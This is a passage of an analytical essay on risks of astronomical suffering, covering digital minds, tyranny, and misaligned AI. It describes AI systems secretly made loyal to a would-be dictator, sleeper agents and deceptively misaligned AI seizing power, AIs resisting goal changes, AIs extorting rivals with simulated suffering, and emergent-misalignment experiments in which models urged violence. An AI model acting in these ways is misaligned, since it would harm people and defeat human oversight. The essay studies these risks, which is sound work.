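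Even if subroutines have experiences, it is unclear whether those experiences would be bad. *What Are Suffering Subroutines*, an introduction Tomasik wrote for his own website, Reducing Suffering, describes 20 programs that write data to the same region of a hard disk, each overwriting the last. At least 19 of them fail if each program's goal is to keep its own pattern there, but all of them succeed if the goal is only for the disk to hold some pattern. Tomasik admits that the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary. A program might also fail to reach its goal without minding.

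Carl Shulman, who first told Tomasik that subroutines might matter, responded to the dialogue by pointing out that subroutines can be happy too, and he prefers the term "sentient subroutines". So for anyone who counts happiness as well as suffering, the existence of subroutines is not in itself a reason to expect a worse world. A designer might be able to choose between a program that enjoys its discoveries and one that gets brief relief from constant discomfort. If both work about equally well, even a little concern for the programs' welfare would favour the first.

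The implications are more troubling for people who count only suffering. Tomasik imagines digital people who live in blissful worlds but whose minds contain processes that keep losing the competition to control the person's behaviour. These processes could not complain because they would have no access to speech. If they count morally, even a utopia would contain suffering, and the total amount of computation might predict future suffering better than how kindly a civilisation treats its citizens. But Tomasik says he is very undecided about whether simple subroutines deserve a lot of moral weight or only a trivial amount.

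### Digital workers and factory farms

Digital workers would be cheap because a firm could copy its best employee a million times and pay for little except hardware and electricity. DiGiovanni compares the danger to slavery. Except when they used corporal punishment, slaveholders mostly did not aim to cause suffering. They wanted cheap labour and gave too little moral weight to the people who provided it. Future owners could treat digital workers the same way.

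This would be a nightmare only if the workers could feel, if they felt bad most of the time, and if their owners had some reason not to fix it. Tomasik doubts that workers built from scratch would feel bad most of the time. Humans evolved to dislike exertion because their ancestors had to save energy, but a robot designed for a task would want to do that task, and might feel only mild unpleasantness when its efforts failed. DiGiovanni is less sure how feasible it is to design minds that suffer little or not at all. If it is very easy, this kind of disaster is unlikely by default, but some owners may not make the effort if it is difficult. Suffering seems harder to prevent in copies of human brains, because they would start with human boredom, loneliness and fear, and their owners might not understand them well enough to remove these feelings.

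People usually cite factory farming as the precedent. The Industrial Revolution made people much richer, but it also caused billions of farmed animals to suffer. DiGiovanni reports that at least 10 billion land animals have died for meat every year since 1970, and that the number had reached about 70 billion a year by 2020. The human population only about doubled over the same period, so the number killed per person more than tripled. Some of these animals did not live on factory farms.

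The comparison with meat production works well in some respects. Animals suffer because farmers and shoppers want cheap meat, not because they want the animals to suffer, and the animals have no votes, money or lawyers with which to object. Ignorance is not the whole explanation. Tomasik observes that many brilliant people know how much suffering meat causes and eat it anyway, which counts against the hope that a more intelligent civilisation would automatically be kinder.

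The comparison with factory farming works badly in other respects. Chickens evolved the capacity for pain and farmers cannot easily remove it, whereas the makers of digital minds may be able to decide what those minds feel. The meat industry also needs animals because meat comes from their bodies, but a firm that wants its accounts done has no reason to build a program that can feel if an unfeeling one is just as good. Finally, the evidence that pigs and chickens can suffer is much stronger than the evidence that any program could.

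Optimists also point to trends against cruelty. DiGiovanni notes that people have gradually extended moral concern to more kinds of beings, and that cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, could eliminate the demand for animal products. But moral concern for animals was already growing during the decades in which the number killed rose sevenfold, so it seems that people can care more about animals while paying for more harm to them. If cultivated meat does end factory farming, it will be partly because it became good and cheap enough to replace meat from animals. That would be encouraging for digital workers if substitutes that can't feel turn out to be cheap as well.

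### How a small share becomes a large number

None of these routes requires suffering to be typical of the future. Tomasik argues that suffering could be rare and its total still exceed anything in history, because life on a planet uses so little of its star's energy. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and plants capture roughly a thousandth of that, so nearly all of the Sun's light is available for computing.

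Let P be the power that a civilisation spends on running digital minds, e the power that one mind needs, and f the share of minds whose lives are dominated by severe suffering. The number of suffering minds is

N = f × P / e.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a civilisation spends 1% of this on digital minds, that each mind needs 1,000 watts (about fifty times as much as a human brain), and that one mind in a billion suffers severely. Then

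N = 10^−9 × (3.8 × 10^24) / 1,000 = 3.8 × 10^12.

That is 3.8 trillion suffering minds around a single star, or about 475 for every human now alive. For the number to fall below today's human population of about 8 billion, the share would have to be below one in 475 billion. For this reason, Tomasik expects colonisation to increase total suffering even if every planet within reach were full of suffering animals and the colonists were determined to help them.

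The same example contains almost a billion other minds for each one that suffers. If their lives are as good as the suffering ones are bad, suffering would have to count about a billion times as much as equally intense happiness, or more, for the civilisation to be worse than nothing. Concluding that suffering will outweigh happiness requires a separate reason to think that f, the fraction of minds that suffer, is large.

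The argument also assumes that the share of suffering minds doesn't depend on the size and wealth of the civilisation. But a richer civilisation could devote more resources to protecting them. Suppose the one in the example set aside a millionth of its computing power to find and help minds in distress. Each suffering mind would then have a thousand times as much computing power devoted to helping it as it uses itself. Tomasik grants something similar. He imagines that people might discover suffering in some routine physical process and learn to re-engineer it, and he expects that most people would agree to do so if it required no big sacrifice of happiness or other values. Preventing rare suffering may therefore take few resources, if somebody notices it and cares.

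A civilisation could try to make up for its 3.8 trillion suffering minds by creating still more happy ones. If a finite amount of happiness can outweigh each mind's suffering, some number of additional happy minds would be enough. But creating them would not prevent the suffering or help the minds that suffer, and on the strictest suffering-focused views it would not make up for any of the suffering either.

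### Whether digital systems can feel at all

Simulated animals, subroutines and digital workers can suffer only if a computer program can have feelings. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) distinguish two positions on what can be conscious. According to substrate neutrality, what a thing is made of does not settle whether it can be conscious, so silicon might do as well as living cells. According to biological essentialism, only living things can be conscious, perhaps because consciousness depends on metabolism or on particular structures in the brain. The strong form of biological essentialism rules out conscious AI. Fernandez and colleagues lean towards substrate neutrality, although they thought that the AI systems of 2024 were probably not conscious. They also separate consciousness, the capacity for any subjective experience, from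 sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A system that was conscious but not sentient might see red without ever feeling pain.

Nobody has a reliable test for either capacity. A program may describe pain because it is repeating what people have written about theirs, and another may feel pain but have no way to report it. AI systems can also become much better at mathematics or programming without anyone learning whether they feel anything.

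If programs cannot feel, the main remaining by-product is the suffering of animals on seeded planets, and the scale argument is much weaker. Doubt about digital sentience reduces both the happiness expected in the best futures and the suffering expected in the worst, though not necessarily equally. Subroutines are much simpler than digital copies of people, so someone who thinks that feeling requires a complex mind could expect happy digital citizens without expecting suffering subroutines.

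Fernandez and colleagues also consider the consequences of being wrong about whether machines are conscious. People who believe that unfeeling machines are conscious may sacrifice the interests of humans and animals for nothing, while people who make the opposite mistake may cause suffering on an unprecedented scale without knowing it. Fernandez and colleagues judge the second mistake to be worse, and recommend that nobody deliberately try to build conscious AI. The second mistake is also more likely to go uncorrected. Digital citizens with friends and legal rights could at least ask for help, but nobody would look for distress in a process they took to be ordinary software.

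## Cruelty, punishment and tyranny with advanced technology

Progress that makes suffering unnecessary does not protect against people who cause it on purpose. Cheap substitutes for meat might end factory farming, but a sadist would refuse a substitute victim that could not feel pain, because he wants the pain. Apart from law and conscience, the human body is the main limit on such people. A torture victim eventually passes out or dies, a prisoner grows old, and guards get tired, but advanced technology could remove these limits.

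### Sentences longer than a lifetime

In 2013 a British court sentenced the mother and stepfather of four-year-old Daniel Pelka to life in prison, with a minimum of thirty years. They had starved, beaten and killed him. The philosopher Rebecca Roache (2013), in *Enhanced punishment*, called these sentences "almost laughably inadequate" and considered how technology might make them harsher. If doctors could stop ageing, a life sentence might last several hundred years. A computer could run a copy of a prisoner's mind a million times faster than a brain, so that the copy lived through a 1,000-year sentence in under nine hours. Prisons could also use research on how people perceive time, which seems to pass more slowly when they are frightened, cold or on certain drugs. Robots could replace human guards, who have to keep prisoners fairly content so that the guards themselves are safe.

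Neatorama's *Technology Could Make Star Trek Real by Making Prison Life Hell on Earth* (2014) quotes a later interview in which Roache said that "a lot of people seem to get out of that punishment by dying". The New Atlantis, an American magazine, did not believe that she was only exploring the idea. But Roache (2014), in *The future of punishment*, wrote that she endorsed none of these methods and wanted people to assess them before anyone adopted them. She does think they raise a problem for retributivists, who hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to their crimes. If the law forbids inhumane punishment, it cannot proportionately punish someone who has tortured a child.

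David Wallace, commenting on the original post, objected that a state which wanted prisoners to suffer more could simply use whips, racks and starvation diets. He said Britain gave these up because it considers them wrong, and that the same reason would apply to new methods. Roache replied that some punishments might be harsher than prison but still humane. In Practical Ethics' *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment* (2014), Luke Davies argued that Roache's examples would be a form of torture. He said a drug that sped up a prisoner's mind, for instance, would make the world around him seem slower and leave him trapped alone with his thoughts.

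A very long life in an ordinary prison would be less obviously terrible. Owen Schaefer pointed out that most people who face execution try hard to get a life sentence instead, so keeping a prisoner alive might do him a favour. Anders Sandberg, who was writing a paper on the subject with Roache, thought that people adapt to bad conditions better than we expect. But someone with complete control of an uploaded mind might be able to stop it from adapting.

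Wallace is right that old methods of torture are already extremely painful. New technology would mainly increase how many minds can suffer and for how long. A thousand copies of a mind, each running a million times faster than a brain, would together live through a billion years of imprisonment in one calendar year. Roache doubts that philosophers will ever settle whether an upload is the original person or only a copy. That uncertainty might stop a court from punishing an upload for the original's crimes, but if uploads can feel, a punished upload would suffer just as much either way.

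Sentences could also grow longer without anybody deciding to lengthen them. Sandberg noted that courts already impose fixed terms so long that they amount to life sentences. If life extension became a human right, prisoners would live to serve those terms in full. Fight Aging!'s *And Now For Something Reprehensible* (2013), a reply to Roache from a website that supports life extension, warned that governments soon apply methods made for the worst offenders to everyone who lacks the influence to escape them. A few thousand people serving 1,000 years each would still fall far short of an s-risk, which would require somebody who wanted to punish vast numbers of people.

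### Sadists and fanatics

In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus describes two motives for deliberately making people suffer. A long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would think carefully before making irreversible choices. Sadists enjoy other people's suffering. Fanatics may believe that making wrongdoers suffer is morally good, and may count most of humanity as wrongdoers. Neither motive depends on a factual mistake that more thought would be sure to correct.

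He and several co-authors return to the subject in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which defines fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty, a division of the world into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means. Most people want only a small number of wrongdoers to suffer, and not endlessly. Fanaticism can remove both limits. The jihadist group ISIS killed other Muslims for not being pious enough, and burned some of its captives alive.

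The essay's most extreme scenario is a hell built with advanced technology. A religious ruler might try to make scripture literally true, or a sycophantic AI system might build the hell its user expected to exist. Althaus and his co-authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed this, and point out that Christianity and Islam reserve such judgement for God. They also say secular regimes could do something similar to "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries".

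To find out how common such wishes are, they surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their criteria for inclusion. They classed participants as "consistent and concerning" if they agreed that people should create hell if it did not exist, chose "forever" as the length of the punishment, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of participants met all three conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. China's high figure suggests that the wish does not require religious belief, since most people there are atheists or agnostics.

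Random clicking probably cannot explain these results. A random clicker would agree with the statement three times in seven and choose "forever", one of eleven options, one time in eleven. Fewer than 4% of random clickers would therefore qualify on these two questions, and fewer still after the question about how many people deserve it. But people who always choose the most extreme option might qualify without meaning it. Althaus and his co-authors also warn that many participants answered inconsistently, that online samples are not representative, and that answers to abstract hypotheticals are unreliable. Building a hell would also take years of work, whereas agreeing with a statement about one takes no effort, and many people who agreed would surely be horrified by the victims' screams.

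### Malevolent people in power

A wish for mass suffering matters much more if the person who has it runs a country. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, call people malevolent if they score very highly on at least some of the traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own gain, with indifference to morality
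- narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration
- psychopathy: callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy or guilt
- sadism: taking pleasure in inflicting pain

These traits tend to occur together, and almost everyone has them to some degree. Many people enjoy a political opponent's minor misfortune, but very few would enjoy watching him being tortured.

Althaus and Baumann's main historical cases are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had the executions of the men who tried to kill him in 1944 filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann also list many other dictators, including Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot, and cite research suggesting that malevolent traits may be unusually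 common among business, military and political leaders. This would not be surprising, since narcissists and Machiavellians tend to crave power and may be good at getting it. They can also be hard to recognise. Churchill, for example, said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler but that he did not think he himself was wrong to trust Stalin.

The evidence that such leaders' personalities caused the atrocities is much weaker. Biographers may look harder for cruelty in a leader who killed millions than in one who governed well. Political chaos favours ruthless people and also makes massacres more likely, and power may corrupt people who were not especially cruel to begin with. Althaus and Baumann raise these doubts, and think fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than leaders' personalities. They still argue that personality matters, because Khrushchev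 and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. The comparison is suggestive, but both men also inherited a state whose possible rivals Stalin had already destroyed.

The later essay gives ideology a larger role. Since 1800, by its count, fanatics contributed to eight of the ten deadliest episodes of intentional mass killing and were responsible for about 69% of all deaths from mass violence. Althaus and his co-authors made these classifications themselves and say they are not historians. Some of the classifications are debatable, but fanaticism would be unimportant only if many of them were wrong in the same direction.

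### Seizing power with the help of AI

Hitler, Stalin and Mao needed soldiers, officials and informers, any of whom could disobey, desert or plot against them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could free a ruler from this dependence. The report considers systems, not yet built in 2025, that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as hacking and designing weapons. It argues that a small group, or even one person, could use them to take over an established democracy.

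Forethought identifies three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup. And the head of an AI company could replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would make the next one loyal in the same way. Eventually, an army would buy robots that passed every safety test and then took part in a coup. Researchers have already built small-scale "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

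*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), an interview by Robert Wiblin, discusses three routes to power. Plotters might turn existing armed forces against the state, a private group might build its own robot army, or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle checks on his authority, perhaps without ever having to use force.

*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an EA Forum post about Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos, predicts that rival companies will catch up quickly and that freely available models will eventually have similar hacking abilities. Small groups would then find it easier to attack important computer systems at a critical moment. This risk is almost the opposite of the one Forethought worries about, which comes from exclusive access. If many groups have equally good AI, more of them can disrupt a government, but it should be harder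 for any one of them to dominate the rest for long. A large lead therefore seems more likely than widespread access to result in a lasting tyranny.

A would-be dictator also has to trust his AI systems. According to Forethought, a coup with deceptively misaligned systems might succeed only until they took power for themselves. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an online version of the report, thinks anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for the AI to take over, because he could not use other people to keep the AI under control.

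### Regimes that never end

An authoritarian government concentrates power but leaves people some private life. A totalitarian one also imposes an ideology, mobilises the whole population and eliminates almost all privacy. Its death toll can understate the suffering it causes. Althaus and his co-authors give the example of North Korea, which has killed a few hundred thousand people in recent decades but keeps most of its 26 million inhabitants in misery.

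War and old age, rather than popular protest, have ended the extreme tyranny of history's most totalitarian regimes. Foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their successors were less murderous, and in China pragmatic officials eventually took over. Technology could make both war and old age less of a threat to tyrants. A ruler who controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. A smaller regime might be safe if defence became much easier than attack, and nuclear weapons have already helped to protect North Korea in this way. Life extension or uploading could keep the ruler alive indefinitely.

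A dictator who did not age would still have to worry about rebels and his own allies. AI surveillance could find dissidents before they organised, and strikes would achieve little if machines did the work. According to Forethought, a new ruler could eventually replace even his closest supporters with loyal AI systems. He could also instruct those systems to pursue his goals far into the future, which would solve the problem of succession if he died. If he lived for 10,000 years, he might lose interest in his old hatreds, but AI systems with fixed goals might continue to act on them.

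There are good reasons to think fanatics will not get this far. Althaus and his co-authors judge that only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan clearly have fanatical governments, and these countries have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. Dogma also leads to bad decisions. The Nazis drove out Jewish scientists and rejected "Jewish physics", which helped ruin their nuclear programme. Fanatics find it hard to make allies, and talented people try to leave the countries they govern. But these disadvantages take time to have an effect, so they would be little help if a fanatic gained control of the most advanced AI while it was still far ahead of everyone else's.

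A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe, but not necessarily a nightmare. A ruler who wants only obedience and admiration may be content with a quiet, well-fed population. Althaus and Baumann imagine a worse case in which Hitler or Stalin had obedient AI and could upload his mind. They call this an s-risk because nobody would be left to restrain the dictator's sadism.

### Whether cruelty would outlast its uses

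The philosopher William MacAskill argues that people rarely seek evil for its own sake, and much of history supports him. Governments have tortured people to extract confessions and frighten the rest of the population. A ruler with perfect surveillance and a robot army would not need confessions or a frightened population, so he might stop torturing people. He would also have no practical reason to look after his subjects, and might neglect or kill them. That would be a catastrophe, but not a future full of suffering.

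One commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that Genghis Khan committed atrocities to build an empire, without needing much ideology. On this view, the real danger is great inequality of power. The reply was that such a conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever and might accept a bargain that a fanatic would refuse. The essay itself notes that torture in Nazi camps, the Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's prisons often seemed to exceed what deterrence or interrogation required, which suggests that some of the cruelty would have continued after it stopped being useful.

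Concentrated power makes rare motives more dangerous. Suppose that 1% of people would build a hell if they could. In a democracy, the other 99% would outvote them. If a single person picked at random ruled forever, the chance of a hell would be 1%, or higher if malevolent people are better at seizing power. But if many independent powers divided up space, fanatics might get a small region and build a hell there. Althaus and his co-authors think that even 1% of the accessible universe would be enough for astronomical suffering.

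In the earlier example of a civilisation around a single star, one mind in a billion suffered by accident. If fanatics controlled 1% of its computing power and used a tenth of that to punish people, one mind in a thousand would suffer, a million times as many. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of this would add 100 times as much to the expected number of suffering minds as the accidents do. If the 99% of minds outside the fanatics' control had lives as good as the victims' lives were bad, the civilisation would still be better than no civilisation at any exchange rate below 990.

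But the example requires nearly 4 billion billion victims, or about 475 million for every human now alive. Someone who thinks that all 8 billion of us deserve to suffer has no obvious reason to make millions of copies of each of us, and a sadist can watch only a limited number of people. A hell for everyone now alive would still be an s-risk if it lasted long enough. But a ruler would fill a large part of the universe with suffering only if he wanted as many victims as possible, or kept creating people whom he then condemned. Althaus and his co-authors argue that fanatics tend to be unusually ambitious, and mention Hitler's thousand-year Reich and the global caliphate that ISIS wanted. But Hitler and ISIS wanted to rule the people who existed and their descendants, not to create more people to punish.

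## Harm from misaligned, nearly aligned and conflicting AI systems

An AI system might fill a large part of the universe with victims without any human wanting it. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, could either cause s-risks or prevent them. With good aims, it could act as a singleton and stop others from causing suffering. The danger is that it might be misaligned, pursuing aims its makers did not intend. Sotala and Gloor think s-risks are about as severe and as probable as extinction risks, though they support the claim about probability by listing mechanisms rather than by calculating it.

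A mistake in such a system's aims could last for a very long time. As DiGiovanni explains, an AI with fixed goals would judge any plan to change those goals by the goals themselves, so it would generally try to keep them. If it also defeated its competitors, nobody could correct the mistake.

### Why an indifferent AI might not leave the universe empty

The usual example of an indifferent AI is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary system that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. It would kill people and animals because they were in its way, then mine other planets for metal. Paperclips feel nothing and need no maintenance, and many writers therefore expect a lifeless universe. According to Sotala and Gloor, earlier work on AI risk mostly covered either extinction or "value extinction", in which some form of humanity may survive but an AI runs the future according to values that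 everyone alive today would find worthless. Either future would have zero value rather than negative value.

Tomasik disagrees in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. To spread across a galaxy, a paperclip maximiser would need robots that could cope with unfamiliar planets and programs that could do science and engineering. It might keep some of Earth's animals for experiments. It might also have to simulate brains and ecosystems in great detail, if they are too complex for simple models to predict. It would have no reason to look for a digital equivalent of anaesthesia, as a human scientist might.

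Sotala and Gloor also worry about the AI's workers. Like Tomasik, who linked pain to rapid learning, they think pain has a useful function, so an AI might build workers that feel it. They add a hypothesis from psychology that fear and disgust push an animal towards a particular response, such as running away, whereas joy encourages play, which builds skills and friendships for later. An AI building obedient workers might therefore have a use for fear but very little for joy.

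Tomasik doubts that workers designed from scratch would feel bad most of the time. He also thinks paperclip production might be monotonous. Once the factories were running, simple machines could repeat the same steps with few accidents, no hunger and no predators. He quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who points out that people need conscious attention mainly to learn something new, and that a superintelligence might have little left to learn. Tomasik partly agrees, but still expects the AI to spend at least a few planets' worth of computing power on science and strategy.

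Computing power would also limit how much the AI could simulate. Tomasik doubts that a computer smaller than a planet could reproduce the planet's physics exactly, so an AI with billions of planets to use could run at most billions of such simulations. It could run many more if it left out most of the detail, though these might contain nothing that can feel. But even a billion accurate copies of Earth would contain a billion times as much animal suffering as the original, if simulated animals can suffer.

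To compare a rogue AI with one whose aims come from humans, Tomasik offers what he calls "made-up estimates" of the suffering each would cause, in arbitrary units:

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | not listed |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | not listed | −100 |
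| Sadists with computing power | not listed | −15 |
| Wild nature, real and simulated | not listed | −3.2 |
| Ways to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Suffering prevented by unforeseen discoveries | not listed | +50 |
| Sum | −210 | −228.2 |

The sums are too close, and the estimates too rough, to say which AI would cause more suffering. Nearly half of the rogue AI's total comes from the remote possibility that it could expand the physical universe. But the table does show Tomasik's reasoning, which is that humans would probably be kinder than a rogue AI but would also want many more minds to exist.

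Tomasik counts only suffering, but a human-inspired AI would presumably also create far more happiness than a paperclip maximiser. A classical utilitarian could therefore strongly prefer the human-inspired AI even if it caused slightly more suffering. A paperclip maximiser's universe might contain hardly any happiness, so even a small amount of suffering could make it worse than an empty universe if one unit of happiness offsets one unit of suffering.

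### Why almost succeeding could be worse than failing

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with a randomly chosen goal is unlikely to aim for more of it. According to DiGiovanni, the danger is greater when designers almost succeed in giving an AI human values, because suffering is then important to its goals. A near miss is an AI whose aims are close to the intended ones but differ in a way that makes the result worse than indifference would.

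On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes two imaginary near misses. In the first, SignFlip, programmers give an AI a perfect description of human values, V, and tell it to maximise V. A stray cosmic ray or a programmer's mistake puts a minus sign in front, and the AI maximises −V. It fills the galaxies it can reach with torment, and the more accurately its makers described their values, the worse the result. In the second, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects much less suffering per mind in this case than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any.

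Sotala and Gloor add that an AI could learn human values accurately but give some of them too much weight. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that learned from the historical record might put such values ahead of preventing suffering. It might also learn from the many times people have celebrated cruelty.

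Tomasik thinks the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as designers get better at giving AI systems human values. A simple model shows why. Let x be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the designers' methods are. Suppose the AI's aims concern human-like minds with probability x, and that if they do, the AI gets every essential detail right with probability x as well. The probability of a near miss is then

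x × (1 − x).

This is zero if nobody tries to give the AI human values and zero if everybody succeeds perfectly. It peaks at 25% when x is one half. Now let success be worth U, let a near miss be worth −N, and count indifference as zero. The expected value of building the AI is

E = x² × U − x × (1 − x) × N.

If near misses are as bad as success is good, E is negative until x reaches one half, and lowest when x is one quarter. If near misses are only a tenth as bad, E becomes positive once x exceeds one eleventh, or about 9%. For someone who cares only about suffering, U is zero, so E is never positive and is highest when x is 0 or 1.

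The average near miss might not be very bad, since an AI with slightly wrong tastes in music or architecture could still create a good world. Tomasik isn't sure that near misses pose a greater overall risk of suffering than other AI systems. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might know enough about human values to avoid the worst agonies, whereas a paperclip maximiser would be indifferent to them. In other near misses, the AI might have a mistaken idea of sentience and so create fewer minds that can feel.

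The case for worrying about near misses therefore depends heavily on rare disasters like SignFlip. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that successfully opposed suffering could remove at most that millionth, but one with reversed aims might create the maximum. On these numbers, giving an AI an aversion to suffering would do more harm than good if the probability of a reversal were above about one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and does not conclude that concern for suffering is harmful. Engineers could also prevent simple sign errors with error-correcting memory, repeated checks, and separate teams that each write down the AI's goals.

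OpenAI made a real sign error in 2019, described in its *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Researchers were training GPT-2, a language model tiny by today's standards, to write text that people liked. Human raters chose the best of four samples, and the model learned from their choices. A bug then reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty meant to keep the model's writing close to ordinary language. The model therefore learned to write fluent text that would get the worst possible ratings. The researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

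Nobody suffered, and the researchers could simply discard the model. But the incident resembles SignFlip, since the training process worked well but in the wrong direction, so the model produced what it was meant to avoid. A sign error in a powerful AI would be far more dangerous if the AI could stop its makers from switching it off, though they would presumably check it more carefully than anyone checked GPT-2.

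### Threats between AI systems

An AI with no interest in suffering could still cause it to put pressure on a rival. DiGiovanni compares this to the suffering that wars have caused, and notes that all sides would be better off avoiding the conflict. To explain why very intelligent systems might still fail to reach a deal, DiGiovanni relies on work about conflict between rational actors, including a 1995 article on war by the political scientist James Fearon. Two of Fearon's explanations are that each side knows things it cannot credibly tell the other, and that neither side can guarantee that it will keep a promise.

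In a made-up example, two AI systems, A and B, both want the same 100 stars. Each would lose the equivalent of 10 stars in a war, and the winner would get all 100. If both know that A has a 60% chance of winning, A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 stars from a war and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any agreement that gives A between 50 and 70 stars is better for both than fighting.

- **Private information.** Suppose each side has a secret weapon, so that A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks A's chance is only 50%. A will not accept fewer than 70 stars, and B will not give up more than 60. A could try to explain how strong it is, but a weak system would make the same claim, and showing B the weapon might allow B to defend against it.
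- **Inability to commit.** Suppose both agree that A's chance is 60% today, but B is growing faster, and in a century A's chance will be 20%. B could then demand a new agreement that left A with no more than 30 stars. B would gladly promise now never to do this, but if nothing can hold B to its promise, A may do better to attack at once and expect 50.

Neither explanation requires a mistake in reasoning, so more intelligence would not necessarily prevent a war. But AI systems might have options that governments lack, such as inspecting each other's code, or building a new system together and giving it control of the disputed stars. This would help only if each side could be sure it was seeing the code its rival really used.

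Such wars would destroy a lot, but they would create a nightmare only if suffering were useful as a weapon. Threatening to torture digital minds might work very well against an AI that shared human values, but it would achieve nothing against a paperclip maximiser, which would care only about threats to its paperclips. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that creates large numbers of suffering minds to extort a rival that wants to prevent suffering, and they warn that even an AI with the simple goal of reducing suffering could attract such threats. A world with one benevolent AI among several indifferent ones might therefore be more dangerous than a world with only indifferent ones.

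A rational threatener would prefer never to carry out its threat, because doing so uses up resources and gains nothing once the other side has refused. To be believed, it might commit itself in advance. Let q be the probability that the target gives in, G what the threatener then gains, and C the cost of carrying out the threat if the target refuses. Making the threat is worthwhile if

q × G > (1 − q) × C.

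Suppose an AI gains 100 units when a threat succeeds and loses 1 unit when a threat fails and it has to carry it out. Making threats then benefits the AI on average if each has more than about a 1% chance of success. The AI could come out ahead even if 98 out of 100 threats failed and it had to carry out all 98. The fewer resources it needs to cause suffering, the more of these unlikely threats are worth making.

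The best protection might be a reputation for never giving in, which would reduce q to zero and make threats pointless. But this works only if the threatener learns of it before committing itself. If each side commits itself without knowing what the other has done, one will refuse to give in and the other will carry out the threat, which both would have preferred to avoid.

Retaliation could also become an aim in itself. Rivals are less likely to attack someone known to take revenge even at great personal loss, which may be one reason humans have vengeful feelings. DiGiovanni suggests that AI training could favour the same trait, or that AI systems could copy it from human writing, and mentions the vengeful behaviour of Bing's chatbot in 2023.

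These arguments rely on analogies with people and states. Human wars usually end when one side wins or both have had enough, and an AI that had not committed itself in advance would have the same reasons to stop. For a conflict to cause suffering on a cosmic scale, the side making the threat would need enough resources to create vast numbers of minds, its target would have to care about them, and the two would still have to fail to reach an agreement. Each condition seems possible, but all three may rarely occur together.

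### Experiments on malicious behaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found by accident that training a language model on a narrow task can cause harmful behavior well outside that task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that had security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious replies to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get money, and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

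In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. They then tested the models on 44 other questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on wrong answers in any of the eight fields made the models broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked how to make money fast, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

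They also trained OpenAI's o3-mini with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for wrong answers instead of showing it examples. Many of the resulting models became broadly misaligned too, even though a single-number reward conveys much less information than a written answer. To find out why, the researchers looked for patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity that grew stronger after the bad training. They called the most important one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

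A model that has learned a lot about human behaviour has also learned what malicious people are like, and a small change in training can push it to behave like them. An AI that knew nothing about people could not go wrong in this way. This is weak support for the worry about near misses.

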